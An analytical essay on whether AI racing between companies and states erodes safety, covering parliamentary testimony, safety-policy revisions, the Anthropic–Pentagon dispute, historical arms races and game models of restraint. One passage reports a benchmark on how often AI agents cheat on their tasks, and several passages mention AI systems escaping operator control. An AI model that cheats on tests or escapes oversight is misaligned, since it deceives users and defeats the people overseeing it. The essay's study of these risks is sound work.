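People who have worked at AI companies should know whether competition reduces safety work. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) reports that on 13 October 2026 MPs heard from four witnesses, then from the companies, and finally from officials. The committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), published three weeks earlier, listed the questions MPs might ask the companies, including how to keep rivalry among firms or states from becoming "a race to the bottom in safety".

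Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI, told the MPs that "the risk tolerance across the industry is catastrophically high". *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs* (Koopman, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo had come to believe OpenAI would not behave responsibly in creating superintelligence. He said he had felt pressure to "mince my words a bit" in public, and that the company had blocked publication of some internal research and forecasts. Steven Adler, who left OpenAI in late 2024, described resistance inside the company to calling its technology dangerous, but accepted that the culture might have changed since then.

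This evidence is first-hand, but most of it concerns how candid companies are. A company might keep a worrying forecast to itself even without competitors, to protect its reputation, its share price or its relations with regulators. Kokotajlo's remark about risk tolerance is more relevant, but he described how much risk companies accept, not how much less they would accept without rivals. His judgement also overlaps with evidence from the models, because he runs the AI Futures Project, whose worked example supplied the 75% chance of catastrophe in Gan's estimate.

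Another former insider, Jacob Coxon, did blame racing directly. Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic and had previously worked at OpenAI, said that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed Coxon's comments. People who resign over safety are bound to be more worried than those who stay, which is a reason to discount what they say. That reason applies much less to Hubinger, who was still working for Anthropic.

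Anthropic replied that it had always been open about the risks. It pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and its responsible scaling policy, which sets out when it should slow down or strengthen its safeguards. The companies do not appear to have given MPs a common answer. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, spoke afterwards of "disarray among the tech giants over the rules needed to keep us safe". The same four companies had appeared before New York City Council eight days earlier. *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports that none of them could tell the council how big the risk was.

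Outsiders depend heavily on former employees for evidence of this kind, and the committee later listed weak whistleblower protection among the ten gaps in Britain's safeguards. Better protection might also improve the evidence, because a current employee with the test records could show whether a company had shortened a test and why, rather than give only a general impression of its culture.

### Safety policies that mention rivals

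The companies' more recent safety policies are better evidence than Google's 2023 plan to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept. That plan concerned an early chatbot and mostly covered false or offensive text, while the newer policies cover catastrophic harm and, in some cases, set out what the company may do if its rivals are less careful.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the clearest example. It allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and determine that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also committed to remaining more protective than the other developer.

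There is a reasonable argument for such a clause. If anybody can already get help with a biological weapon from a rival's model, OpenAI protects few people by refusing. The argument is much weaker for loss of control, because each system that escapes its operators adds to the danger, however many have escaped already. The clause could also lead to a slow decline in safety standards, with each company staying slightly more careful than the worst one as the worst one gets worse.

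Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it revised a policy that had committed it not to train more capable models unless it already had adequate safeguards. *Time* reported the change under the headline "Anthropic drops flagship safety pledge". In the new version, the company promised to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Its leaders argued that stopping alone would not help anyone if less careful developers carried on.

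This is the best evidence for Osborne's third premise so far, because a company weakened a commitment about catastrophic risk and gave its competitors as a reason. It also closely resembles the situation in *Racing to the precipice*, where only a team with a lead can be safe without losing the race. But weakening a promise does not necessarily reduce safety work. Anthropic may have continued every test it did before, and it also promised to publish more about its risks. Saeri and colleagues cite the *Time* report, along with a critical analysis of OpenAI's framework, as evidence that self-regulation may fail. That seems a fair judgement about how far to rely on voluntary pledges, but the evidence does not establish that either company has released a less safe model as a result.

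### Pressure from armed forces

All of these clauses are about rival companies. There is less evidence that rivalry between states weakens safeguards, though Google's conduct provides some. In 2023 Jen Gennai told MPs that Google would not develop technology for use in weapons. Google removed that pledge from its published principles in February 2025. Its executives wrote of a global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead in AI. Google also had commercial reasons, since defence contracts are valuable. The pledge limited who could use Google's technology and for what, so its removal does not show that Google tests less carefully.

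Anthropic and the US defence department clashed much more directly in 2026. The department had awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, directed that the department's AI contracts permit any lawful use. Anthropic was willing to accept any lawful use except mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that select and attack targets with no human involvement.

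Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out the company's reasons in a public statement on 26 February. He objected that the best AI models were not yet reliable enough to control autonomous weapons, but he did not oppose such weapons in principle and thought they might prove critical to national defence. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the department on improving reliability and that the department had not accepted.

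The department answered that it had no interest in either use, and that a private company should not dictate what the armed forces could lawfully do. It gave Anthropic until the next day to agree. It threatened either to declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might exploit, or to use emergency powers to compel it. Anthropic refused. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department, which it said included protections covering both uses. Anthropic sued in March. The cases depended on the government's powers and the company's right to speak, and had little bearing on whether the weapons would be safe.

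The department's stated complaint was about who decides, and even a government with no foreign rival might resent a supplier that set conditions on a weapon. The dispute therefore does not prove that military competition removes safeguards, although Hegseth had described military AI as a race that speed would win. If the department was telling the truth about its intentions, removing the limits would have changed nothing on the battlefield in the short run, but the limits would have mattered later if a war or a Chinese advance had changed those intentions.

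The dispute is stronger evidence of how the two kinds of rivalry combine. Hegseth could threaten to drop Anthropic because other companies were ready to supply the armed forces. A supplier with no competitors could have insisted on its terms much more easily. OpenAI's agreement complicates this, because if its protections were as strong as it said, the department had accepted from one company roughly what it refused from another. In any case, the government pressed Anthropic to remove a safeguard, and the company refused and suffered for it.

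Nothing in the dispute shows that the armed forces skipped a test. Skipping one would be the direct military equivalent of what Osborne claims about companies, but evidence of this is the hardest to get because armies rarely publish test results for new weapons.

### Evidence on the other side

Armed forces have their own reasons to want reliable systems, since commanders dislike weapons whose behaviour they cannot predict. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, as revised in 2023, called for realistic testing and for senior officials to review certain kinds of these weapons before the armed forces developed or fielded them. Vincent Boulanin made a similar point when he told peers that the military was a slow sector. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, both sides said they did not want current models to control fully autonomous weapons, though both also thought the United States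 had to stay ahead of China.

Companies also have customers who care about reliability, and some of the results are measurable. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares how often AI agents cheat on the tasks they are given. Across 25 scenarios, the differences were enormous:

| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
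| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The developers of these models compete for many of the same customers, yet their results differ much more than they should if competition forced everyone down to the same low standard. The results for Google's two models differ by a factor of nearly eight, although the company made both under the same commercial pressure. Evidently, competing developers still have a great deal of choice about how their models behave. OpenAI also had the lowest rate of cheating with one of the most capable models, so this kind of care need not make a company fall behind.

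But a racing company would do this kind of safety work anyway, because customers who ask for working software and get a faked test result will eventually notice. Gray Swan's figures do not measure the safety work that no customer would pay for, which is what companies would cut first in the economic models. Nor do they show what these companies would have done with fewer rivals. And if the danger comes from the least careful developer, an impressive result from the best AI model is only modest comfort when another cheats in more than half its runs.

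The White House accord is better evidence that competitors can take on burdensome safety work that customers do not demand. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, with minimum standards for internal controls due a month later. An auditor takes up staff time and may find something embarrassing, so a company that cared only about speed would not want one.

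The agreement is also consistent with the theory of a race to the bottom, because six companies that accept the same auditors' deadline lose little ground to one another. But the agreement is voluntary, and the companies may have signed it partly to avoid stricter laws. How much safety work it produces will depend on what the auditors may inspect and whether anyone must act on their findings. It binds American companies in their dealings with one another but leaves the Pentagon and Chinese developers free to set their own pace.

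## What earlier arms races led to

Lord Grey, foreign secretary when Britain entered the First World War, wrote afterwards that "Great armaments lead inevitably to war". Osborne's warning to MPs is persuasive partly because it recalls that history, but she made a different claim, that racing causes carelessness. Political scientists have spent decades testing Grey's claim by counting arms races and wars. They have hardly measured whether racing causes carelessness, so the historical evidence on that question has to come from particular cases.

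### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, served in an ambulance unit during that war and began to put its causes into equations. He imagined two countries with stocks of arms *x* and *y*. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives his equations as:

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The left side of the first equation is how fast the first country's stock of arms grows. This rate rises with the rival's stock, and *k* measures how strongly the country reacts. The rate falls as the country's own stock grows, because arms are a burden. Richardson called *a*, which measures this effect, the "fatigue" factor. The last term, *g*, is a fixed grievance that would make the country arm even against an unarmed neighbour. The second equation works the same way for the rival.

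Suppose both countries have a fatigue of 1, a reaction of 0.5 and a grievance of 1. When each has a stock of 1, each adds arms at a rate of 0.5 − 1 + 1 = 0.5. At a stock of 2 the three terms cancel out, and both countries stop adding arms. If the reaction is 1.2 instead, each country adds arms at a rate of 1.4 at a stock of 2 and at a rate of 3 at a stock of 10, and arming grows without limit. In general, arming levels off if the product of the two fatigues (*ab*) is greater than the product of the two reactions (*kl*), and grows without limit if it is smaller.

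Because the condition multiplies the two reactions, one country that reacts weakly can be enough to stop a race. If one side reacts at 2 and the other at 0.4, the product is 0.8 and arming settles. But the country that reacts weakly ends up with a stock of 7 while the other has 15, which is what people who fear falling behind want to avoid.

A race can also happen without an aggressor. If the reaction stays at 1.2 and an equal amount of goodwill (−1) replaces the grievance, two countries that start with stocks below 5 will disarm, but if they start above 5 they will race, even though neither has a complaint against the other. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of university lecture notes, quotes Richardson's suspicion that much of what people call aggressive intent is "really only defensiveness".

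Richardson tested the model on the defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary. Their total rose from £199.2 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913, and the annual increase grew from £5.6 million to £50.3 million. When he plotted the increases against the totals, they fell close to a straight line, as they would in a runaway race, but he had only four points. As Smith notes, the same growth could appear if each country were arming for domestic reasons, or if two countries were both responding to a third. Later researchers have found little evidence that the equations hold for long. India and Pakistan seemed to follow them from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern broke down at about the time both became nuclear powers.

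The equations also don't show whether a runaway race will end in war. It might end in bankruptcy instead, and Richardson found that historians mentioned an arms race before only 10 of the 84 wars between 1820 and 1929. He said his model described what people would do "if they did not stop to think", so it is better at showing how a race could escalate than at predicting how governments will respond.

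### Counting races and wars

Michael Wallace, whose spending test Scharre used to argue that there is no AI arms race, started the modern statistical debate. His *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979) examined 99 serious disputes between major powers. He multiplied the rates at which the two sides' arms spending had been growing and counted a high product as an arms race. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 became wars, compared with three of the other 71.

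Critics found two faults in Wallace's method. It multiplied the two sides' growth rates, so a build-up by one country could be mistaken for a race. Growth of 20% on one side and 2% on the other gives the same product as growth of 6.3% on both. Wallace also split the world wars into pairs of opposing countries. A war of three countries against two makes six pairs, so a single war could count as six apparent confirmations.

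Diehl (1983), in a reply also called *Arms Races and Escalation*, changed the coding and the index, and most of the effect disappeared. Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tried different measures of an arms race on different lists of disputes. She found a positive and significant link between arms races and escalation whichever she used, and dropping the contested pairs from the world wars made little difference. The table includes one of her tests, on 257 disputes.

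| Study | Disputes after an arms race that became wars | Other disputes that became wars |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 25% | about one in eight |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

Diehl also reported that almost 77% of the wars in his data had no arms race before them. But most wars would lack one even if races were dangerous, because most disputes of any kind had no race before them. Sample's figures are probably the best guide of the three. In them, a dispute that follows a race is about three times as likely as other disputes to become a war, though nearly three quarters of disputes that follow a race do not.

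All three studies start from disputes, so their data leave out any arms race that frightened two countries into avoiding disputes altogether. To avoid this problem, Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, listed arms races between strategic rivals from 1816 to 1993 whether or not a dispute followed. They found that arms races made both disputes and wars more likely, and found no sign that they deterred anyone.

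This still does not prove that the arming caused the wars, because hostile countries tend both to arm and to fight. In a hypothetical example, half of 100 hostile pairs of countries arm, and 30% go to war whether they arm or not. Ten of 100 friendly pairs arm, and none go to war. Among the 60 pairs that armed, 15 fight, which is 25%. Among the 140 that did not, 15 fight, which is 11%. Arming looks dangerous in these figures although it has no effect. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, asked for tests that could tell whether the link is direct, indirect or spurious in this way. Gibler and colleagues tried to allow for hostility by modelling the outbreak of a dispute separately from its growth into a war, and still found a link. But hostility is hard to measure, and a statistical model can adjust only for the part of it that has been recorded.

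Glaser (2004), in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, argues that if a country really needs more arms to be safe, building them is its best policy even if the build-up might provoke a war, because the alternatives are worse. An arms race makes war unnecessarily likely when a government arms more than its situation requires. On this view, it is more useful to ask whether the United States and China have judged their own danger correctly in AI than whether arms races in general cause war.

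A more recent paper, *Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025), studied 161 countries over 75 years and found that higher spending did not raise the risk of conflict in the short run. A 12% increase in spending was associated with a 2% fall in the likelihood of conflict ten years later, but also with 1.8% more battle deaths a year when wars did happen. In democracies the long-run fall was 3.6%, while in autocracies the risk rose by 0.84%. These results are limited as evidence about arms races, because spending by one country is not a race and most of the conflicts were civil wars. For direct fighting between pairs of countries, the paper found no significant effect in either direction.

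### The races before 1914

Germany's navy laws of 1898 and 1900 began a plan to build two capital ships for every three British ones. According to 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015), Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz meant the fleet to deter Britain and press it into accepting Germany as an equal empire. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so superior that it devalued both the ships Germany had already built and Britain's lead in older ships, which gave Germany a fresh chance to catch up.

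World History Encyclopedia's *The Anglo-German Arms Race* points out that Britain won the naval race but war still broke out. Stevenson (2016), in *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914*, thinks the competition between armies mattered more. The naval race was already slowing, while the six great powers' defence spending had risen by about half between 1908 and 1913. Russia reorganised its army in 1910 to mobilise faster. Germany passed army laws in 1912 and 1913, France lengthened military service from two years to three, and Russia approved a further large expansion in July 1914.

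By then German generals believed that they were stronger than they would be in 1917, when new railways would carry Russian troops to the front up to 30% faster. France and Russia also felt strong enough not to back down. Stevenson concludes that the race was necessary for the war but far from sufficient. He finds the same pattern in 1870, when French and Prussian commanders both thought it a good moment to fight. Yet between 1887 and 1893 a similar series of army bills and diplomatic tensions led to a stable balance, with more weapons on each side and no war.

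Many people drew the opposite lesson to Grey's from the 1930s, that democracies had brought on a war by arming too little. History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?* calls that lesson as crude as Grey's. Britain and France did respond to German rearmament from 1935, and by 1939 Hitler accepted that time was against him. He attacked Poland rather than wait to fall further behind. In both 1914 and 1939, the danger was greatest when a country expected its rivals to pull ahead. This counts against racing to AGI, since a country that gained a large lead would give its rival the same fear.

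Stevenson's account only partly fits the common view, described in Military Strategy Magazine, that arms races create a sense of urgency and blind leaders to their other options, which would be a kind of carelessness. The German generals had correctly calculated that their advantage was shrinking.

The best naval example of carelessness with the weapons themselves comes from the war that followed. At Jutland in 1916, three British battlecruisers blew up and more than 3,000 men died. Many historians blame crews who had stacked propellant outside the magazines and left protective doors open so that the guns could fire faster. This is a small-scale example of Osborne's third premise, since the sailors gave up a safeguard for speed to beat an enemy. But it happened in wartime, the crews who took the risk were the ones killed, and the navy tightened its rules afterwards.

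### The nuclear race

The American atomic bomb project began as a race with Germany. In November 1944 an Allied intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that German scientists were nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project soon afterwards because its purpose had gone, but nearly everybody else stayed. The first test took place in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. The United States was still fighting Japan, and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union. The race had supplied the project's money and people, but the work continued after the Allies learned that Germany had dropped out. Similarly, American laboratories would probably not close if someone proved that China was not racing to superintelligence.

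The Manhattan Project's record on safety is mixed. In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, and Hans Bethe and others worked out that it would not, well before there was a bomb to test. But the army did not warn families living near the test site, because it wanted secrecy, and fallout landed on them. The developers took much more care over a danger that would have killed them too than over one that fell on other people. The economic models of AI races assume the same behaviour.

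Haste does not explain everything that went wrong. Two Los Alamos physicists died from radiation after accidents while handling the same plutonium core by hand. The accidents happened in August 1945 and May 1946, both after Japan had announced its surrender.

In the late 1950s American analysts feared that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles, far more than the United States, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on closing this "missile gap". In September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, American intelligence cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. The United States was ahead, but it still later deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In Richardson's terms, Americans had been reacting to a *y* that existed mostly in their own forecasts, and the missiles they built became part of the *x* that Soviet planners had to react to.

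Fear of a surprise attack also led the US Air Force to keep bombers carrying hydrogen bombs in the air around the clock during the 1960s, so that a Soviet strike could not catch them all on the ground. In January 1961 one of these bombers broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two bombs fell out. A government weapons engineer later concluded that a single simple switch had prevented one of them from exploding. Crashes in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968 scattered plutonium. The air force ended the flights after the Greenland crash, which it could do partly because missiles in silos and submarines had by then made a surprise attack less frightening. The flights are the clearest nuclear example of rivalry reducing care, because the air force knew that bombers crash and accepted that risk because it feared the Soviet Union more.

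The false alarms are harder to classify. On 9 November 1979 screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, showed a massive Soviet attack, because data from an exercise had got into the live system. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip produced false counts of incoming missiles, and bomber crews started their engines. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system indicated an attack by five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real first strike would involve many more than five and reported a malfunction. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds.

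A bad chip or a misplaced exercise could happen in any organisation. The rivalry probably did not cause these faults, but it made them dangerous because each side kept weapons ready to launch within minutes. The Soviet alarm supports Osborne better, since according to several later accounts the Soviet Union put its satellites into service before engineers had dealt with known faults. In all three cases people checked the warning against other evidence or common sense, so they were still taking some care after more than thirty years of competition.

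### Sverdlovsk

On 2 April 1979 a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, released anthrax spores into the air. At least 66 people died. Most of the victims lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant, and livestock died up to 50 kilometres away. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, a story that Russia's government abandoned only in 1992. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme, later wrote that one shift had removed a clogged air filter and the next had started the machinery without replacing it. He was not at the plant and had heard this from others.

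The Soviet Union had hardly anyone to race against in biological weapons when the Sverdlovsk accident happened. The United States had renounced them in 1969, and both countries had signed a treaty banning them in 1972. The Soviet government then secretly expanded its programme, and many of the people in it reportedly believed the Americans were cheating as well. Belief in a race can therefore be enough to keep a dangerous programme going. Sverdlovsk also shows that a country can expand its programme even when its rival holds back, which is what supporters of racing fear China would do.

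Competition probably did more harm here through secrecy than through haste. A vaccine factory might also have left out a filter, but it could have warned the neighbours and told local doctors what their patients had inhaled. This plant's owners could do neither without admitting that they had broken the treaty.

### The nuclear war that did not happen

The Cold War ended without a nuclear war, although 42 years passed between the first Soviet atomic test in 1949 and the collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991, and the two sides had tens of thousands of warheads at its height. This counts against the claim that arms races end in catastrophe.

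Luck could be part of the explanation. If the chance of nuclear war had been 10% a year, the chance of avoiding one for 42 years would have been about 1%, so the risk was probably not that high. At 5% a year the chance of avoiding war would have been 12%, and at 1% it would have been 66%. A peaceful outcome is therefore consistent with a risk that most people would consider intolerable, since even 1% a year means a 63% chance of war over a century. Rendall and colleagues complain that governments behave as if deterrence will work for ever because it has worked so far. They expect the same complacency if the first attempts to align AGI appear to succeed.

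Kempkey and colleagues also attribute the containment of proxy wars, in which the superpowers backed opposing sides, to management that was sometimes "barely successful" rather than to low risk. In their view, these wars didn't spread because the superpowers could talk to each other, had hours to decide, could restrain or disown their clients, and knew what the other would not tolerate. Kempkey and colleagues expect AI to weaken some of these protections, particularly the time to decide.

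A further objection is that people can look back on an arms race only if they survived it. If 100 worlds each ran a 5% risk of war every year for 42 years, about 12 would avoid war, and historians in all 12 could write that deterrence had worked. If the other 88 had no historians left, everyone who looked back on a Cold War would see one that had ended without war, however dangerous it had been.

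This objection is weaker for nuclear weapons, because most nuclear wars would probably leave some survivors. People in many of the 88 unlucky worlds would know what had happened, so finding ourselves in a peaceful world is some evidence about the risk. Someone who began by thinking a 1% and a 5% annual risk equally likely could reasonably give the lower figure an 85% chance after 42 years without a nuclear war. The objection applies fully only to a disaster that kills everyone, such as the worst form of loss of control. Philosophers disagree about how to reason in that case, but on one common view, a long period without such a disaster would be no evidence of how likely it had been. Near misses are better evidence for that kind of risk, because people survive to investigate them.

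### How far AI resembles these weapons

Some of this history applies directly to AI. Governments still have to guess what their rivals are hiding, as the Americans did before 1961, and a state that expects its rival to overtake it may prefer to act early. Secrecy can still prevent people from learning about an accident that puts them at risk.

AI development is funded differently from the arms race before 1914. Battleships brought in no revenue, and the cost of ships and then of armies pushed the German government into deficit. It paid for its 1913 army law with a one-off wealth tax, and would have found it very hard to get another round of spending through parliament. Richardson's fatigue term describes this kind of limit. AI models, by contrast, bring in revenue and attract investors, so a country can build up its capacity without asking taxpayers for most of the money. With less fatigue,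 a milder reaction to the rival is enough to start a runaway race. Private firms also have more influence over the pace than they did before 1914, because AI companies decide how fast to build the leading models. Stevenson judges that business lobbyists in the earlier period were too weak to force up arms production by themselves.

If AI comes to do most of the work of improving AI, Richardson's model changes more fundamentally. Greater capability would then speed up further growth instead of slowing it, so the fatigue term would change sign and capability would grow without limit even without a rival. Smith reports an argument by the economists Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator that technologies with increasing returns, in which each addition is worth more than the last, should mean the end of Richardson's approach. The strongest country would pull further ahead, and weaker ones would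 have an incentive to turn to other methods, such as terrorism.

AI also differs from a warhead because it can act. The bombs at Goldsboro did nothing more once they had landed. A contagious pathogen is a closer comparison, since it may keep spreading after it escapes a laboratory, but it does not work out how to avoid the people trying to contain it. Rendall and colleagues regard the dangers of losing the race and of starting a war as familiar from earlier arms races, and only the loss of control as new. The Cold War offers little reassurance about losing control of AI, because nobody faced that risk then.

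Even the dangers known from earlier arms races may be harder to manage with AI. Rendall and colleagues note that the superpowers took decades to develop procedures for avoiding nuclear war, and that no comparable procedures exist for AI more capable than people. Analysts disproved the missile gap by counting launch sites in satellite photographs, but nobody can count AI in that way.

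## Whether rivals can agree to limits

In January 2023, according to the transcript published by UK Parliament, Aaron Bell asked Michael Cohen whether regulation could really remove the danger of an AI seizing control, since the rules would need to be global and nobody would be obliged to follow them. Cohen replied with the example of a button on Mars that is labelled as giving geopolitical dominance but kills everyone if pressed. If every government knows what the button does, none has a reason to race for it. Cohen thought that a shared understanding of the risks of AI would likewise let governments agree on rules against dangerous designs.

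The button is an easy case because pressing it is certain to be fatal. A state developing AI faces only a chance of catastrophe and also has a chance of winning, so it may decide to take the risk.

### When knowing the danger is enough

As an illustration, suppose two states each choose whether to race or hold back. Winning is worth 1, ending level is worth 0.5 and losing is worth 0. A catastrophe is worth −*C* to both states. If only one state races, the chance of catastrophe is *p*, and the racer wins if none occurs. If both race, the chance of catastrophe is *q*, and they end level if none occurs.

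A state that races alone can therefore expect (1 − *p*) − *pC*, while its rival can expect −*pC*. If both race, each can expect 0.5(1 − *q*) − *qC*. If neither races, each gets 0.5.

| | Racing alone | Holding back while the rival races | Both racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C* = 1, *p* = 0.1, *q* = 0.2 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 |
| *C* = 1, *p* = 0.3, *q* = 0.4 | 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1 |
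| *C* = 9, *p* = 0.3, *q* = 0.4 | 0.7 − 2.7 = −2.0 | −2.7 | 0.3 − 3.6 = −3.3 |

With a 10% chance of catastrophe from one racer and 20% from two, each state races whatever the other does, because it gets 0.8 instead of 0.5 if its rival holds back and 0.2 instead of −0.1 if its rival races. Both end up with 0.2 when they could have had 0.5. They already agree about the danger, so explaining it again would not help. They need an agreement and some means of verification, which is checking that each party is keeping it. Suppose that a state which catches its rival cheating in time starts racing too, so that the cheat gets 0.2 instead of 0.8. If the chance of being caught in time is *d*, cheating is worth 0.8 − 0.6*d*, which is less than 0.5 once *d* is above one half. Inspectors could therefore miss some cheating and still deter it, as long as they caught enough of it early enough for the other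 state to respond.

When the chances rise to 30% and 40%, each state holds back if it expects the other to, because holding back is then worth 0.5 and racing 0.4. If it expects the other to race, it races too, because racing is then worth −0.1 and holding back −0.3. Let *t* be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 0.8*t* − 0.3 and racing is worth 0.5*t* − 0.1, so a state should hold back only if *t* is more than two thirds. Neither side wants to cheat an honest partner, which makes verification easier, since inspectors only have to reassure each side that the other is holding back.

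Cohen's reasoning works without inspectors when the catastrophe is bad enough. With *C* = 9, each state holds back even if it is certain that the other will race, because holding back yields −2.7 and racing yields −3.3. But this depends on a second racer making catastrophe more likely. If the chance of catastrophe were 30% whether one state raced or both did, joining the race would yield 0.35 − 2.7 = −2.35, which is better than −2.7, so a state would join a race it thought terrible. In this example, staying out is the better choice only if the second racer raises the chance of catastrophe by more than about four percentage points. A government that says "they will build it anyway" may accept everything Cohen says about the button but doubt that its own restraint would make much difference.

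Both governments also have to hold this belief. If American officials put themselves in the first row of the table and Chinese officials put themselves in the second, the Americans will race regardless, and the Chinese, expecting this, will race too unless they think the catastrophe so bad that they would stay out anyway. The two governments have not sounded equally worried. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) describes Xi Jinping urging AI safeguards at the White House in September while Donald Trump resisted curbs. But a country that is behind has its own reasons to favour curbs, so Xi's words do not prove that China is more alarmed.

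### The nuclear precedent

Osborne told MPs there was some reason for hope, because the world had been "pretty good" at regulating the use of nuclear weapons for several decades, even though those weapons also offer a strategic advantage. But Osborne said governments would first have to see advanced AI as comparably dangerous.

The history of nuclear arms control gives this hope some support. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, inspectors account for nuclear material in countries that have promised not to build a bomb. The United States and the Soviet Union did not have to trust each other or stop being rivals to limit their missiles. They began in 1972, when each could count the other's silos by satellite, and in 1987 they agreed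 to let inspectors into each other's missile bases.

Four months after Osborne gave evidence, Lord Browne of Ladyton asked Lawrence Freedman what an arms control regime for autonomous weapons might look like. Freedman told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that he could not say any arms control looked very promising. He gave the example of landmines, which armies were laying all over Ukraine despite campaigners' great efforts to get rid of them. Later events have supported his view. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, worried about Russia, decided in 2025 to leave the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

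Freedman's second objection was that, with AI in particular, it is hard to say what one is trying to stop. Armies first became interested in autonomous vehicles as a way to probe roadside bombs, a use nobody would want to ban. The technology that sends a drone to look at a trench may not differ much from the technology that sends it to drop a grenade there. Soldiers in Ukraine were also improvising with equipment that no state had designed. He said a government's signature used to give some assurance that something would not happen, but far more people can now direct the technology themselves.

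His third objection was that negotiators may be working on a problem that is already a year and a half, or even a month, out of date. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports a finding by the UN's scientific panel on AI that the length of software tasks AI agents can manage is doubling roughly every four to seven months. If that continued through three years of treaty talks, the tasks would become between 35 and 500 times as long. A treaty that listed forbidden capabilities would be obsolete before anyone signed it, while one that limited the inputs to AI, such as computing power, would last somewhat longer.

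Osborne and Freedman differ partly because Osborne had in mind a few very powerful systems, while Freedman was answering a question about battlefield weapons. Very few states can build nuclear weapons and everyone would notice their use, so they are a reasonable precedent for the systems Osborne had in mind but a poor one for drones.

Freedman expected restraint to be "self-generated", with countries deciding for themselves what they would rather not do and hoping that others were thinking along similar lines. Such restraint needs no treaty, but a government can drop it as easily as it adopted it. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is a self-imposed rule of this kind. In June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum ordering an update to the directive within 90 days, according to Tanner and colleagues. The same memorandum orders officials to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly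 limit how the government uses their products. The update might make the directive stricter or looser, but other countries have no say in the changes.

### What inspectors could check

Computer chips are AI's closest equivalent to enriched uranium. Training the most capable models takes enormous numbers of advanced chips, which very few factories can make. Nearly all come from one Taiwanese company, TSMC, which depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Governments could in principle record who buys each batch and ask to see the chips later.

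This gets harder as China makes more of its own chips. In a November 2026 interview, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, spoke of a "paucity of orders" from China for the H200, the best Nvidia chip it is allowed to buy, as Chinese companies try to build up their own supply. He added that they were probably many years behind (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). An agreement could then no longer rely on Western suppliers' records, and inspectors would need to visit Chinese factories as well.

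Large data centres are hard to hide. The biggest use as much electricity as a city, and satellites can photograph the buildings, power lines and cooling equipment. The UN panel put the American share of computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers at roughly 75% and the Chinese share at 15%, so an agreement between the two countries would cover most of the hardware needed to train the largest models. But satellite images can't show whether a data centre is being used to train a dangerous model or to answer customers' questions.

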